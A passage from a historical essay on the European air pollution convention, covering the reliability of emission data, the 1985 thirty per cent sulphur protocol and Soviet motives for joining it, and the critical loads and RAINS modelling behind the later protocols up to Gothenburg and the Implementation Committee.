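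None of this rules out deliberate falsehood in a particular country. The large Eastern revisions show that the mid-1980s figures were a weak basis for measuring progress by East Germany or Poland, but much of the problem came from weak inventories. The Soviet refusal to publish a map was a different problem, because how much a government discloses about where its sulphur came from is independent of how accurate its estimates are.

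### Western figures by the same standard

Western data had many of the same faults. In 1985, after experts warned that its environmental information was of low quality, the European Community set up a programme to improve it. One part, CORINAIR, was to count emissions of sulphur dioxide and two other kinds of pollutant in the twelve member states by a common method. The experts finished the inventory for 1985 only in 1990. The later sulphur figures of most Southern European governments match CORINAIR's exactly, so these governments seem to have dropped their earlier figures and adopted CORINAIR's.

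Before that, each country had used its own method. Some counted emissions plant by plant, while others multiplied a few national fuel totals by average factors. They also defined industries and fuels differently, so two countries with identical power stations could have reported different emissions. Di Primio put the uncertainty in the reported totals at no less than plus or minus 10 per cent and applied that figure to the whole set.

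The measurements that might have exposed Eastern errors also had problems. In a field intercomparison at Langenbrügge, West Germany, in 1985 and 1986, results from different samplers differed systematically by up to 20 per cent. Because different laboratories had analysed the samples, the organisers could not be sure what had caused the differences. When EMEP's experts later inspected 25 stations, they suspected that four were too close to pollution sources or too high up to represent their region.

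By this standard, Eastern totals in the 1980s were worse than Western ones, but only in degree. The Soviet Union differed more from the West in keeping the locations of its emissions secret. Western governments had published a map of their emissions as early as the OECD survey of 1974, so a neighbour could notice that a known power station was missing from a map square and ask about it. Outsiders could not check the Soviet list of border fluxes in this way.

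### Nobody asked too closely

The convention's members reviewed one another's progress in a friendly manner and avoided the question of whether the reports were true. The centres stored the reported emission figures and in principle took them at face value. The annual meeting had no inspectors, but it could ask for better information. In 1987 it requested the basis for the 1980 sulphur figures, including the emission factors for each type of source.

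Di Primio held that real verification required an international body that could install and run its own monitoring. EMEP did not meet this condition, because its centres were national institutes and governments ran its stations. He concluded that the network could have provided a sound basis for verification, but that the parties had never used it that way. After about 15 years, a small group of insiders had a good idea of which countries were keeping their promises but largely kept it to themselves. One experienced senior official told him that a frank discussion of compliance had needed a favourable political situation, which came only with the end of the Cold War.

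That restraint probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to take part. The Soviet government would not reveal where its power stations were, and it would certainly not have let foreign inspectors into them. But the restraint also meant that other members could detect a deception only if it was large and most of the sulphur in the air was Soviet.

In 1991 the Moscow centre stopped calculating fluxes for other countries. That year the Executive Body approved guidelines under which every party should report its emissions by source type and, for modelling, in squares 50 kilometres wide, a ninth of the area of the old ones. It also appointed a task force on emission inventories, which set up a panel on verification. In the years that followed, some countries still submitted gridded data late or not at all.

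Emission figures were still disputed after the secrecy ended. *The FMI emission inventory and source-receptor calculations across Finland's eastern border* (Hongisto, 2015) reports that the emission data EMEP's Western centre was using for north-western Russia were significantly lower than those in other European inventories.

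## 1983–1987: the thirty per cent sulphur protocol

In 1978 West Germany helped lead the opposition to the convention. By the time the convention took effect in March 1983, the West German government wanted the parties to cut their sulphur emissions, mainly because of the state of its own forests.

### Forest damage in West Germany

Around 1980, German foresters noticed firs and then spruces losing their needles, sometimes on hills far from any factory. Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, argued that acid rain washed nutrients out of the soil and released aluminium, which damaged the roots. He expected large areas of forest to die. News magazines took up the warning, and the damage became known as *Waldsterben*, or forest dieback. Dieter Jost writes in the UNECE history that the magazines drew on years of scientific papers, which had never alarmed the public by themselves.

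The first national survey, in 1982, classed about 8 per cent of the forest as damaged. The figure rose to 34 per cent in 1983 and 50 per cent in 1984, partly because the surveyors had changed their method. In March 1984 Time's *A treaty to curb acid rain* reported a widespread belief that acid rain was slowly killing a third of West Germany's forests. But the surveys counted trees as damaged if their crowns were thin or yellowing, and most of those trees survived. Later research pointed to several causes, including drought, ozone and a shortage of magnesium in the soil. Sulphur dioxide did kill whole stands of spruce in the mountains between Czechoslovakia and East Germany, where the gas was most concentrated. But the evidence that acid rain explained the damage across German forests was weaker than Norway's evidence about its lakes, which had hardly influenced Bonn.

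The West German government changed its policy shortly before a conference on acidification in Stockholm in June 1982, and announced the change there. Jost gives as a second reason for the change that engineers could now wash most of the sulphur out of flue gas, using a technique that Germans had developed and the Japanese had improved. In 1983, the year the Greens entered the federal parliament, Bonn ordered large power stations to make deep cuts in their sulphur emissions. West German electricity companies would then have to pay for cleaning whatever other countries did, so the government had good reason to want its neighbours to bear similar costs.

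### The Nordic proposal and the Ottawa group

The Executive Body first met from 7 to 10 June 1983. Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that each party reduce its sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993. Lars Björkbom says the Nordic governments mainly wanted to get talks moving. He remembers hesitant support from West Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada. The United States and Britain reacted very negatively, and the Soviet bloc at first opposed the proposal. The Executive Body agreed that emissions or their transboundary fluxes had to fall by 1993–1995, but not by what percentage.

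The supporters then began to gather commitments outside the formal negotiations. In September, at a symposium in Karlsruhe, the former Dutch environment minister L. Ginjaar suggested national targets, such as a 30 per cent cut in five years. Canada invited sympathetic ministers to Ottawa the following March. Hans Martin explains that Canada's talks with the United States on acid rain were making no progress, and that the Canadians hoped the United States would eventually join the group.

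Ten governments signed a declaration in Ottawa on 21 March 1984: Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Willem Kakebeeke lists Britain instead of Finland in the UNECE history, but the text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad's *Verdrag betreffende grensoverschrijdende luchtverontreiniging over lange afstand* (1984), shows that this is a mistake. The press soon called them the "30% club".

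Members of the club promised to cut their emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993, and they invited the convention's other parties to cut either emissions or fluxes by the same percentage. The flux option was therefore a concession to newcomers. The Netherlands had often argued that its cuts before 1980 should count, but it had to prove that it could make the full 30 per cent cut from 1980 before it received an invitation.

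According to Kakebeeke, the Soviet government complained that Canada had not invited it and claimed that it could already have accepted a 30 per cent cut in fluxes, though not in emissions.

### The Munich conference

West Germany brought the Eastern governments in through an environment conference it called for June 1984 in Munich. The conference's main purpose was political, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three East-bloc nations agree with West to reduce pollution*. Bonn wanted to keep the Soviet bloc engaged in joint projects after NATO had begun to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Success was far from certain. NZPA-Reuter's *Conference to debate tackling air pollution* reported that East Germany had attended the preparatory talks in May but Moscow had boycotted them.

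Jost recalls that a simple calculation, made over an afternoon and evening in Munich, convinced the officials that 30 per cent was feasible. Flue-gas cleaning removed 80 to 95 per cent of a plant's sulphur dioxide. Installing it at every large power station that burned coal or high-sulphur oil would cut national emissions by about 30 per cent in most countries, and switching to cleaner fuels would cut them further. A country whose power stations produced half its sulphur emissions could achieve a 30 per cent cut by fitting equipment that removed 90 per cent to the stations responsible for two thirds of power-station emissions.

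The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Soviet Union, East Germany and Bulgaria joined the 30 per cent pledge at Munich. It remarked on the frankness of the chief Soviet delegate, Yuri Izrael, who said that the proportion of oaks in Belarus's forests had fallen from 4.8 to 3.9 per cent, probably because of pollution.

The British minister William Waldegrave disputed that Moscow had joined. In Hansard's *Atmospheric pollution*, he told Parliament that the Soviet Union had signed nothing and had only said it would "strive" to cut fluxes by 30 per cent, "a very different matter". He was defending Britain's refusal to join, so he had an interest in making the Soviet pledge look small. But his account agrees with Kakebeeke's on the Soviet preference for fluxes, and the conference set no targets in its final document, in which it asked the Executive Body to give the highest priority to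 a specific agreement.

A working group under Jim Bruce, a Canadian, received the task in September 1984 and finished it in only about half a year. When Britain tried to introduce an alternative text, Soviet delegates objected that signing was voluntary, so countries unable to meet the target should not stop the others from finishing. But Martin remembers the talks as difficult until Valentin Sokolovsky and his Eastern colleagues agreed to the programme at the last minute.

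### What the protocol required

Ministers and other representatives signed the protocol in Helsinki in July 1985. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1987) requires each party to cut either its yearly sulphur emissions or its transboundary fluxes to at least 30 per cent below their 1980 level, as soon as possible and by 1993 at the latest. Under the convention, governments had only to "endeavour" to limit pollution, with no numerical target or deadline.

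Each party must also report its national emissions every year and explain how it calculated them. EMEP supplies annual calculations of fluxes and deposition. Parties must draw up national programmes for reaching the target and study whether they need to go further. A country that joined after 1990 could have until 1995 to reach the target. The protocol contains no penalty for missing the target, and a party can give notice to leave after being bound by it for five years.

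### How a flux can fall faster than emissions

The word "or" in Article 2 matters most for a large country. Its transboundary flux is the sum

$$F = \sum_r f_r\,E_r$$

where $E_r$ is the emission of region $r$ and $f_r$ is the share of that emission which crosses the border.

A hypothetical country emits 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, 4 million in the west, near its neighbours, and 6 million far to the east. Over a year, 30 per cent of the western emissions and 3 per cent of the eastern emissions leave the country.

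| Million tonnes a year | West | East | National total | Flux across the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 1.38 |
| 1993, west cut by 40% | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 (down 16%) | 0.90 (down 35%) |
| 1993, west cut by 40%, east growing | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10.0 (no change) | 0.95 (down 31%) |

The country meets the flux target in both cases, even when growth in the east cancels the entire western cut. Its neighbours still benefit, because about 0.4 million tonnes less reaches them. For Finland or Norway, a flux target was arguably more useful than a national one, since a cleaner smelter in Siberia would have done little for their lakes.

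However, Article 2 does not specify which neighbour has to benefit, so a government could clean up the plants that polluted one country and leave alone those that polluted another. Fluxes also depend on the weather, and the protocol does not specify how to allow for it. If the winds carried a tenth less sulphur out of a country in 1993 than in 1980, that country would be a third of the way to its target without having cut any emissions. Modellers could avoid this by using the same weather for both years, but the protocol requires only "appropriate models".

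### Why Moscow could accept

The Soviet government had first considered cleaning flue gas. According to Sokolovsky, a project to fit desulphurisation equipment to the large units of the Ryazan power station, south-east of Moscow, proved very expensive, and the authorities rejected it.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union was replacing coal and fuel oil with natural gas, for reasons that had little to do with acid rain. Gas contains almost no sulphur by the time it reaches a power station. Soviet planners expected further conversions in the European part of the country to cut sulphur emissions there by at least 43 per cent between 1980 and 1993, well above the 30 per cent that the Nordic countries were proposing. Sokolovsky adds that emissions in European Russia were 50.3 per cent lower in 1993 than in 1980, though by then the Soviet economy had collapsed.

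His account explains why the target was cheap, but not why the Soviet Union preferred fluxes. Kakebeeke attributes this preference to secrecy about where Soviet industry was located, the reason Moscow had given for sending border fluxes to EMEP instead of a map. But a target for national emissions needs only a national total, which the Soviet Union was willing to report and Article 4 required from every party.

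The planned cut of 43 per cent applied only to the European part of the country. If that part produced less than about 70 per cent of all Soviet sulphur emissions, lowering the national total by 30 per cent would also have required cuts in Asia. The nickel smelters at Norilsk in Siberia were among the largest sources of sulphur dioxide in the world, and switching power stations to gas did not reduce the sulphur released from the smelters' ore. With a flux target, Moscow could largely ignore the smelters. No Soviet document or memoir confirms this motive for preferring a flux target, but it fits the figures better than secrecy does.

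### Björkbom's missile hypothesis

Björkbom doubts that the environment had much to do with the Soviet change of mind. He begins with the Executive Body's meeting in June 1983. After the United States and Britain had rejected the Nordic proposal, Sokolovsky, who was in the chair, adjourned the session to consult the other Warsaw Pact delegations. Most of the other delegates were still in the room and could overhear them. After the discussion, the Eastern delegations, with one exception that Björkbom does not name, leaned towards the proposal but did not commit themselves.

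At the time, the United States was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany in response to the Soviet SS-20s. Many West Germans opposed the deployment, including the Greens and others on the left who also wanted cleaner air. Björkbom thinks that Moscow and its allies "most likely" saw an opportunity to divide NATO. By moving towards the Nordic position, they could appeal to the missiles' opponents on another issue where Washington and London were unpopular. He also suspects that the major powers reached a political settlement during a late-evening consultation at Munich. He saw the adjournment and the new position but inferred the motive, and he admits that nobody has revealed what the powers said to one another.

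Press reports from Munich support part of his argument. According to NZPA-Reuter, the Soviet Union and its allies used the conference to raise the arms race, submitting a draft preamble on its disastrous environmental consequences. The Americans replied that an environmental conference was no place to discuss nuclear weapons. *The Christian Science Monitor*'s "News In Brief" reported that the dispute held up the final agreement until the delegates found a wording that linked the environment to peace and security without mentioning the arms race.

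Other facts fit the hypothesis less well. The Soviet Union boycotted the preparatory talks that West Germany had arranged, which a government courting West German opinion would have been unlikely to do. Deployment had already begun by June 1984, so the best moment to influence it had passed, yet the Soviet Union went on to sign the protocol and ratify it in 1986. NATO was also divided over sulphur without Soviet involvement, since six of its members had joined the Ottawa group before any Eastern government made the pledge.

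Sokolovsky mentions gas, costs and deadlines but never missiles. As the official in the chair, he is not a neutral witness, and he might have left out such a tactic even twenty years later. The two accounts can both be right, since the gas programme explains how Moscow could accept 30 per cent at almost no extra cost, and the missile dispute may explain the timing of its announcement. The gas account has better support, because without something like the gas programme the promise would have been expensive, whatever Moscow hoped to gain in West Germany.

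### Who joined in the East

Memoirs in the UNECE history differ on how many states signed the protocol. Jost and Martin give 19, while Björkbom and Kakebeeke give 21. The signature pages in the UN treaty series contain 21. The current UN status list, *Protocole à la Convention sur la pollution atmosphérique transfrontière à longue distance*, includes only 19 because East Germany and Czechoslovakia no longer exist and appear only in its notes. The lower figure in the memoirs may come from such a list.

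Kakebeeke also places Czechoslovakia outside the protocol, which is wrong. Its representative signed, and a British government list from November 1985, in Hansard (1985), includes it. The UN record gives these dates for the Eastern states, with "ratified" covering acceptance and approval:

| State | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 9 July 1985 | 10 September 1986 |
| Belarus | 9 July 1985 | 10 September 1986 |
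| Hungary | 9 July 1985 | 11 September 1986 |
| Bulgaria | 9 July 1985 | 26 September 1986 |
| Ukraine | 9 July 1985 | 2 October 1986 |
| Czechoslovakia | 9 July 1985 | 26 November 1986 |
| East Germany | 9 July 1985 | never |
| Poland | no | no |
| Romania | no | no |

Belarus and Ukraine followed Soviet policy, and the gas programme covered their power stations too. Bulgaria had taken the pledge at Munich. *The Christian Science Monitor* did not include Hungary among the three states it named there, but Hungary signed the protocol a year later. Hungary was then bringing its first nuclear power station into service, which made a promise to cut sulphur easier to keep.

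Czechoslovakia's decision is harder to explain. In 1984 it admitted that its forests were dying but would not promise a cut, and its sulphur pollution was far worse than East Germany's or Britain's, according to a Viennese newspaper cited by The Christian Science Monitor. It signed a year later. Soviet pressure is a likely reason, and with the deadline eight years away, signing required little at first.

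East Germany pledged the 30 per cent cut at Munich and signed the protocol at Helsinki, but the UN record shows no ratification before the state ceased to exist in 1990. It depended on sulphurous brown coal. The option of cutting only the sulphur that crossed its borders, instead of total emissions, helped little because nowhere in so small a country was far from a border. Signing improved its standing with West Germany, but ratifying would have bound it to a cut it may have doubted it could make.

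Poland faced the same difficulty and did not sign. It got nearly all its electricity from coal, was deep in debt and was still building a very large brown-coal power station at Bełchatów. Only parties to the convention could sign the protocol, which was open for signature from 8 to 12 July 1985, and Poland ratified the convention a week too late. But it could have joined the protocol at any time afterwards, and it never did. The fear of firm commitments that Polish delegates had expressed in 1978 and 1979 is a better explanation than the late ratification. Romania had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not eligible in 1985.

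The protocol needed 16 ratifications to enter into force. Austria supplied the sixteenth on 4 June 1987, and the protocol took effect on 2 September. Six of the 16 came from the Eastern bloc. Only 14 Western signatories had ratified by 1990, so without the East the protocol would not have taken effect before its deadline.

### The British and American objections

Britain and the United States objected that the 30 per cent figure was not based on what lakes or forests could tolerate. Björkbom, whose own government had proposed the figure, says they were right. A uniform percentage also ignores where sulphur falls. In EMEP's table for 2000, Britain, which had not signed the protocol, emitted 582,500 tonnes of sulphur, and Italy, which had, emitted 461,500. Norway received 13,300 tonnes from Britain but only 500 from Italy. At those rates, a 30 per cent cut in Britain's emissions would have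 spared Norway about 4,000 tonnes, and the same percentage cut in Italy's about 150.

Britain also complained about the base year. Waldegrave announced that Britain aimed to cut emissions by 30 per cent from the 1980 level by the end of the 1990s, which would put them 47 per cent below their 1970 peak (Hansard 1985). These figures imply that emissions had already fallen by about 24 per cent between 1970 and 1980, a reduction that did not count under the protocol. With 1970 as the baseline, Britain would have met a 30 per cent target before the Munich conference. The Americans made a similar argument, and neither government wanted international commitments to drive its domestic policy.

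By June 1984 Britain had achieved nearly 20 of the 30 percentage points, as Waldegrave told the Munich conference (Hansard, 1984). He put the cost of the rest at £600 million and did not think it worth the money. Cost was probably the main obstacle, since the government accepted the same percentage with a later date and no legal obligation. Although the 30 per cent figure lacked a scientific basis, a target based on damage might well have been stricter for Britain, whose sulphur fell on some of the most sensitive lakes in Europe.

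Jost concedes that the scientific basis was poor and defends the thirty per cent figure on practical grounds. It gave negotiators something clear to discuss, and its supporters regarded it as a first step. In 1984 governments had no agreed measure of how much acid each region could bear. Setting a different target for each country would have required them to settle who was damaging whom, which they had been arguing about since the 1970s.

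Jost also says the protocol was easy to verify. If a country chose the emissions target, anyone could compare two national totals to see whether emissions had fallen by at least 30 per cent, provided the totals were accurate. A flux target took more trust, because outsiders could not check the Soviet fluxes this way.

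## 1988–1999: later protocols based on damage and cost

Nine years after the 30 per cent protocol, governments signed a second sulphur protocol in Oslo that set a separate emission ceiling for each country. By then scientists had mapped how much pollution Europe's soils and lakes could tolerate, and modellers had worked out which cuts would protect them most cheaply.

### Critical loads

A critical load is the level of pollutant deposition below which an ecosystem suffers no known significant harm. The legal definition, which Byrne quotes, includes the words "according to present knowledge", so new research can change the figure. For gases that harm plants directly, such as ozone, scientists instead set a "critical level", a concentration in the air.

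The idea of critical loads came from Scandinavia. UNECE's history of the convention names Jan Nilsson of the Swedish environment agency as a leading promoter. A Nordic working group published a first attempt in 1986, but very few delegates believed in the idea when it reached the convention's working group on effects in 1987. Two workshops in 1988, at Skokloster in Sweden and Bad Harzburg in West Germany, won over more of them. Some delegations still thought it "unrealistic" to apply critical loads to Western Europe. To satisfy them, the parties named their planned working group on critical loads the Working Group on Abatement Strategies.

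There is little evidence that the Soviet Union helped promote critical loads. Soviet health officials were used to thresholds, since they had set maximum permissible concentrations for pollutants in city air since the early 1950s. The Soviet Union also signed the 1988 protocol that made critical loads the basis for later cuts. But it broke up in 1991, the year the first full map appeared. According to UNECE, Eastern experts found it hard to take part even in the early 1990s because they had few foreign contacts and faced a language barrier.

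For a forest soil, the calculation is a balance between the acid that arrives and the substances that neutralise it, mainly calcium and magnesium:

$$CL = W + D - U + L$$

$W$ is the amount of these substances that weathering releases from the rock, and $D$ is the amount arriving from the air. $U$ is the amount that trees take up and foresters remove as timber. $L$ is the acidity that can drain through the soil without harming the roots. The unit is the equivalent per hectare per year, and one equivalent of acid corresponds to 16 grams of sulphur.

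On granite, $W$ might be 150, $D$ 100, $U$ 150 and $L$ 150. The critical load is then 250 equivalents, or 4 kilograms of sulphur per hectare. If the rock weathered faster and released 1,150 equivalents, the critical load would be 1,250, or 20 kilograms.

A map square contains many soils and lakes, so the mapmakers had to choose one value for all of them. They sorted the ecosystems in a square by critical load and picked the value that would protect a given share of the area. A 1991 map showed the deposition that would protect 99 per cent of forest soils. Byrne reports that the reduction targets excluded the most sensitive 5 per cent of each square because protecting them would have cost too much.

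A Dutch centre at Bilthoven compiled the European map. Fourteen countries had named institutes to supply national data by 1991. For the others, the centre used general information on soils, forests and weather. Every square on the map received the same percentage of protection, which made the map look fair to neighbouring governments.

### Two countries with different targets

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. A granite region of one million hectares receives 10 per cent of A's sulphur and 2 per cent of B's. A region of the same size with lime-rich soil receives 2 per cent of A's and 10 per cent of B's. Each region receives 12,000 tonnes a year, or 12 kilograms per hectare.

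With the critical loads calculated above, the lime-rich region can take 20 kilograms per hectare and is in no danger. The granite region can take 4 but receives 12, an excess of 8. If the governments agree to remove 60 per cent of that excess, deposition on the granite must fall by 4.8 kilograms per hectare, or 4,800 tonnes in all.

Equal percentage cuts would have to be 40 per cent in both countries, a total of 80,000 tonnes of sulphur. A alone could achieve the same result for the granite by cutting 48,000 tonnes. The two countries emit the same amount and export the same share of it, but most of B's exported sulphur falls on soil that can neutralise it.

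### RAINS and the cheapest set of cuts

The example leaves out the cost of the cuts, which was most governments' objection to them. In 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Laxenburg near Vienna, began to build a computer model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), that included this cost. Scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had founded IIASA in 1972.

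RAINS needs four kinds of information: forecasts of energy use and the resulting emissions, the cost of the available controls in each country, EMEP's source–receptor matrix, and the map of critical loads. For each country, the modellers rank the controls by cost per tonne. This gives a cost curve, which usually starts with cheap measures such as cleaner oil and rises steeply towards the end.

The computer then solves the following problem:

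$$\min \sum_i C_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij}\,(E_i - x_i) + b_j \le T_j \ \text{ for every square } j$$

Here $x_i$ is the cut in country $i$, and $C_i(x_i)$ is its cost. $E_i$ is the country's emission before the cut, $a_{ij}$ is the fraction of that emission that lands on square $j$, and $b_j$ is the deposition there that nobody can assign to a country. $T_j$ is the highest deposition the governments will accept in that square.

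In the example, A can cut its first 40,000 tonnes of sulphur for €500 a tonne and any more for €3,000 a tonne. B can cut 25,000 tonnes for €300 a tonne and any more for €1,000 a tonne. The computer compares these cuts by the cost of keeping a tonne off the granite. A tenth of A's sulphur and a fiftieth of B's lands there, so each tonne kept off costs €5,000 with A's cheap cuts, €15,000 with B's cheap cuts, €30,000 with A's expensive cuts and €50,000 with B's expensive cuts. The computer uses the cuts in that order until deposition has fallen far enough.

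| Plan | Cut by A (tonnes) | Cut by B (tonnes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 40,000 | 40,000 | €42.5 million |
| A alone | 48,000 | 0 | €44 million |
| Cheapest combination | 43,000 | 25,000 | €36.5 million |

All three plans protect the granite equally well. In the cheapest one, B spends €7.5 million even though most of its sulphur falls on soil that is not at risk. The calculation minimises the total cost but does not determine who should pay it.

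A model of this kind also needs accurate emission totals. Omitting the same smelter from every report hardly affected a percentage target, but in RAINS it would distort the country's own ceiling and the deposition calculated for its neighbours. Romania reported that it had emitted 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1980. According to UNECE, everybody knew the figure was fictitious, but Elena Ceaușescu, the dictator's wife, had personally approved it, and officials could not correct it until after her execution in 1989. The corrected figure was 1,055,000 tonnes.

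### Choosing the goal

From 1989, the negotiators sent questions to the modellers and received calculations at their next meeting. An early result showed that no feasible set of controls could bring deposition below the critical load everywhere in Europe.

Governments then tried "target loads", under which each country would decide how much deposition to accept on its own territory. The choices were arbitrary, and a strict target in one country could impose heavy costs on another. Some governments never submitted targets, and negotiators dropped the idea in 1992.

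Norway's delegation had suggested reducing the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere. This became known as gap closure. For a closure of $g$, the target in each square with an excess is

$$T_j = CL_j + (1-g)\,(D_j - CL_j)$$

where $D_j$ is the existing deposition. Negotiators chose a scenario with a $g$ of 60 per cent as the starting point for the final talks. A sensitive area could still receive more than its critical load, but every such area would see an improvement. The modellers later estimated that this approach saved several billion euros a year compared with equal percentages that would have protected the same ecosystems.

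### Why negotiators trusted the model

Scientists from East and West worked together on RAINS at IIASA years before the Berlin Wall came down, so it was hard to dismiss as a tool of one alliance. But few Eastern governments had to rely on it during the Cold War. Negotiations on the second sulphur protocol began only around 1990, and most of the trust in RAINS grew during those talks.

Governments supplied many of the figures used in the modelling. A delegation that disliked a result could check the figures for its own emissions or critical loads, and disputes about these were easier to discuss than those about targets. The task force that supervised the modelling admitted officials, environmental groups and industry as well as scientists. Its experts did not recommend a policy, and the negotiators decided how much protection to pay for.

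The negotiators at the Oslo talks also received results from two British models, ASAM from Imperial College in London and CASM from the Stockholm Environment Institute's centre in York. Byrne thinks that using three models fostered respect for the process. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the models could share the same errors. All three used EMEP's calculations of how sulphur travels, and ASAM took its cost curves from RAINS.

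Most of this comes from UNECE's chapter on the models, written by people who built them or chaired the task force. They admit drawbacks, including that only a few experts understood RAINS in detail and that a group devoted to consensus could become a "closed shop". In practice, negotiators relied on advisers they trusted to explain the results.

### The protocols from Sofia to Gothenburg

The first of the later protocols, on nitrogen oxides, still used one rule for almost everyone. These gases form when fuel burns at high temperature in engines and power stations. They turn into acid, and they also fertilise land and water until a few fast-growing plants crowd out the rest. The protocol was signed in Sofia on 31 October 1988. According to the text published by the United Nations, the parties had to bring their emissions or transboundary fluxes back to the 1987 level by the end of 1994. The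 United States chose 1978 as its base year. The parties also promised to negotiate further cuts based on critical loads.

By 1994, 19 of 25 parties had met the target, and their combined emissions were 9 per cent below those of 1987, according to InforMEA, a United Nations website on environmental treaties. Twelve governments had made a separate, non-binding promise in Sofia to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 per cent by 1998. Byrne reports that only three kept it.

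The next protocol, signed in Geneva in November 1991, covers volatile organic compounds, the vapours that escape from petrol, paint and solvents. In sunlight they react with nitrogen oxides to form ozone, which irritates the lungs and damages crops. The protocol generally required countries to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 1999, usually from 1988 levels. Countries with low emissions could hold them steady instead, and some large countries had to make the full cut only in the regions whose emissions affected their neighbours.

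The Oslo protocol of June 1994 replaced the uniform percentage cut in sulphur emissions with a ceiling in tonnes for each country. Compared with 1980, Germany had to emit 83 per cent less by 2000, while Greece did not have to make any cut by that date. Britain accepted cuts of 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010, and Poland accepted 37 and 66 per cent by the same dates. Large new combustion plants also had to meet emission limits. The United States did not sign the protocol.

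In Aarhus in 1998, governments signed two protocols on poisons that accumulate in living things or soil. Neither used critical loads. The protocol on heavy metals requires the parties to cut emissions of lead, cadmium and mercury below their levels in 1990 or another agreed year, and to phase out leaded petrol. The other covers 16 persistent organic pollutants, which break down very slowly. It bans some pesticides outright, restricts others such as DDT, and requires cuts in by-products such as dioxins. It was later the starting point for a worldwide treaty, the Stockholm Convention of 2001.

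Negotiators used RAINS again for the Gothenburg protocol of 1999, this time to consider several pollutants and their effects together. The protocol sets ceilings for 2010 on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds, and ammonia, most of which comes from farming. Nitrogen oxides contribute to acidification, excess nutrients and ozone, so cutting them can reduce all three problems, a saving that a model treating each problem separately would miss. The modellers made more than 30 main runs before the negotiators settled on a level of ambition, and hundreds more to test the results. For almost every country, the estimated benefits were two to five times the costs, mostly because of better health and less damage to buildings.

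Most of these agreements took years to enter into force. According to UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), the Oslo protocol took effect in August 1998, the two Aarhus protocols in late 2003 and the Gothenburg protocol in May 2005. By then the Gothenburg protocol was already becoming outdated, and governments revised it in 2012.

### Who joined in the East

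Bulgaria ratified the Sofia protocol in March 1989 and Belarus in June, both before the Berlin Wall fell, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. After 1991, the former Eastern bloc states differed in which protocols they ratified. The table shows their status in 2020, with "signed" meaning signed but not ratified.

| State | Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | Organic compounds, 1991 | Sulphur, 1994 | Both Aarhus protocols, 1998 | Gothenburg, 1999 |
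|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | joined | no | signed | no | no |
| Belarus | joined | no | no | no | no |
| Ukraine | joined | signed | signed | signed | no |
| Poland | joined | no | signed | signed | signed |
| Romania | no | no | no | joined | joined |
| Bulgaria | joined | joined | joined | joined | joined |
| Hungary | joined | joined | joined | joined | joined |
| Czech Republic | joined | joined | joined | joined | joined |
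| Slovakia | joined | joined | joined | joined | joined |

Some states joined late. According to the United Nations, the Czech Republic joined the Oslo protocol in 1997 and Slovakia in 1998, but Hungary did not join until 2002 and Bulgaria until 2005. These four countries and Romania wanted to join the European Union and would have to adopt its pollution rules anyway, which made the protocols easier to accept. Poland had the same incentive but held back, probably because it depended heavily on coal.

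Russia's absence mattered more because its territory reaches the borders of Norway and Finland, and the Soviet Union had been the first state to ratify the convention. Russia signed the Oslo protocol but did not ratify it, so it had no binding sulphur ceiling after the 1985 protocol's target date.

### The Implementation Committee

Until 1997 no standing body examined whether individual countries kept their promises. That year the Executive Body created the Implementation Committee, made up of nine parties to the convention. A government can bring a case against another or report its own failure. The secretariat can also refer a country if it notices a possible breach in the reports.

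The committee hears the country's explanation, decides whether the country has broken its obligation, and recommends a response to the Executive Body. It cannot fine anyone. In practice it asks for a timetable, a list of planned measures and regular progress reports. If a country makes no progress, the wording sharpens from "disappointment" to "strongly urge".

Finland reported itself for missing its target under the 1991 protocol on organic compounds. Road traffic was its largest source of these emissions, and officials had expected them to fall as drivers replaced old cars, but the recession of the early 1990s delayed those purchases. The Executive Body found Finland in breach in 2001 and reviewed its progress in 2002. By 2003 Finland had reached the target, and the parties closed the case. Sweden had also reported itself under the protocol, then recalculated its emissions and found that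 it had complied all along.

By the end of 2003 the committee had considered ten cases. Five countries had reported themselves and the secretariat had referred the other five, so no government had reported another. Slovenia was the only formerly communist country among them, and its case concerned a breach it expected in the future.

The committee had a clearer effect on reporting. Countries supplied 86 per cent of the emission data due under the first sulphur protocol in 1998 and 99 per cent in 2003. But the committee relied on the governments' own figures, and by 2003 it had never asked outside experts to check them.

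### Targets and existing plans

Critics of the protocols argue that governments mostly promised what they already intended to do. Byrne notes that some scholars attribute the success of the 30 per cent sulphur protocol mainly to industrial decline and changes in energy policy. The same criticism could apply to the later protocols, because governments made "national bids" for their ceilings after RAINS supplied a scenario. The Oslo protocol's emission limits for large plants came from a European Community directive based on a 1983 German law, so they required little of countries that already obeyed the directive. The European Commission was so dissatisfied with the Gothenburg ceilings that it did not sign the protocol.

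Missed targets do not necessarily show that countries had promised more than they expected to happen anyway. In 2001 a third of the parties to the protocol on organic compounds were in breach. But Finland had counted on new cars that drivers did not buy, and Ireland's economy grew much faster than anyone expected. Both countries' targets may well have matched their plans, which then went wrong.

European law provides better evidence that the protocols influenced policy. Byrne finds that the European Union adopted part of its air pollution law to meet commitments under the convention. In 2001 it used the same critical loads and model results as the Gothenburg Protocol to set stricter national emission ceilings, which its courts could enforce. The calculations that governments had learned to accept while negotiating the protocols probably changed policy more than the protocols' own emission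 limits did.

Even a ceiling that only copies a government's plan can make the plan harder to abandon, because a government that falls behind has to explain itself to the other parties. At the end of 2003, Norway, Italy, Greece, Ireland and Spain were still explaining why they had fallen behind.

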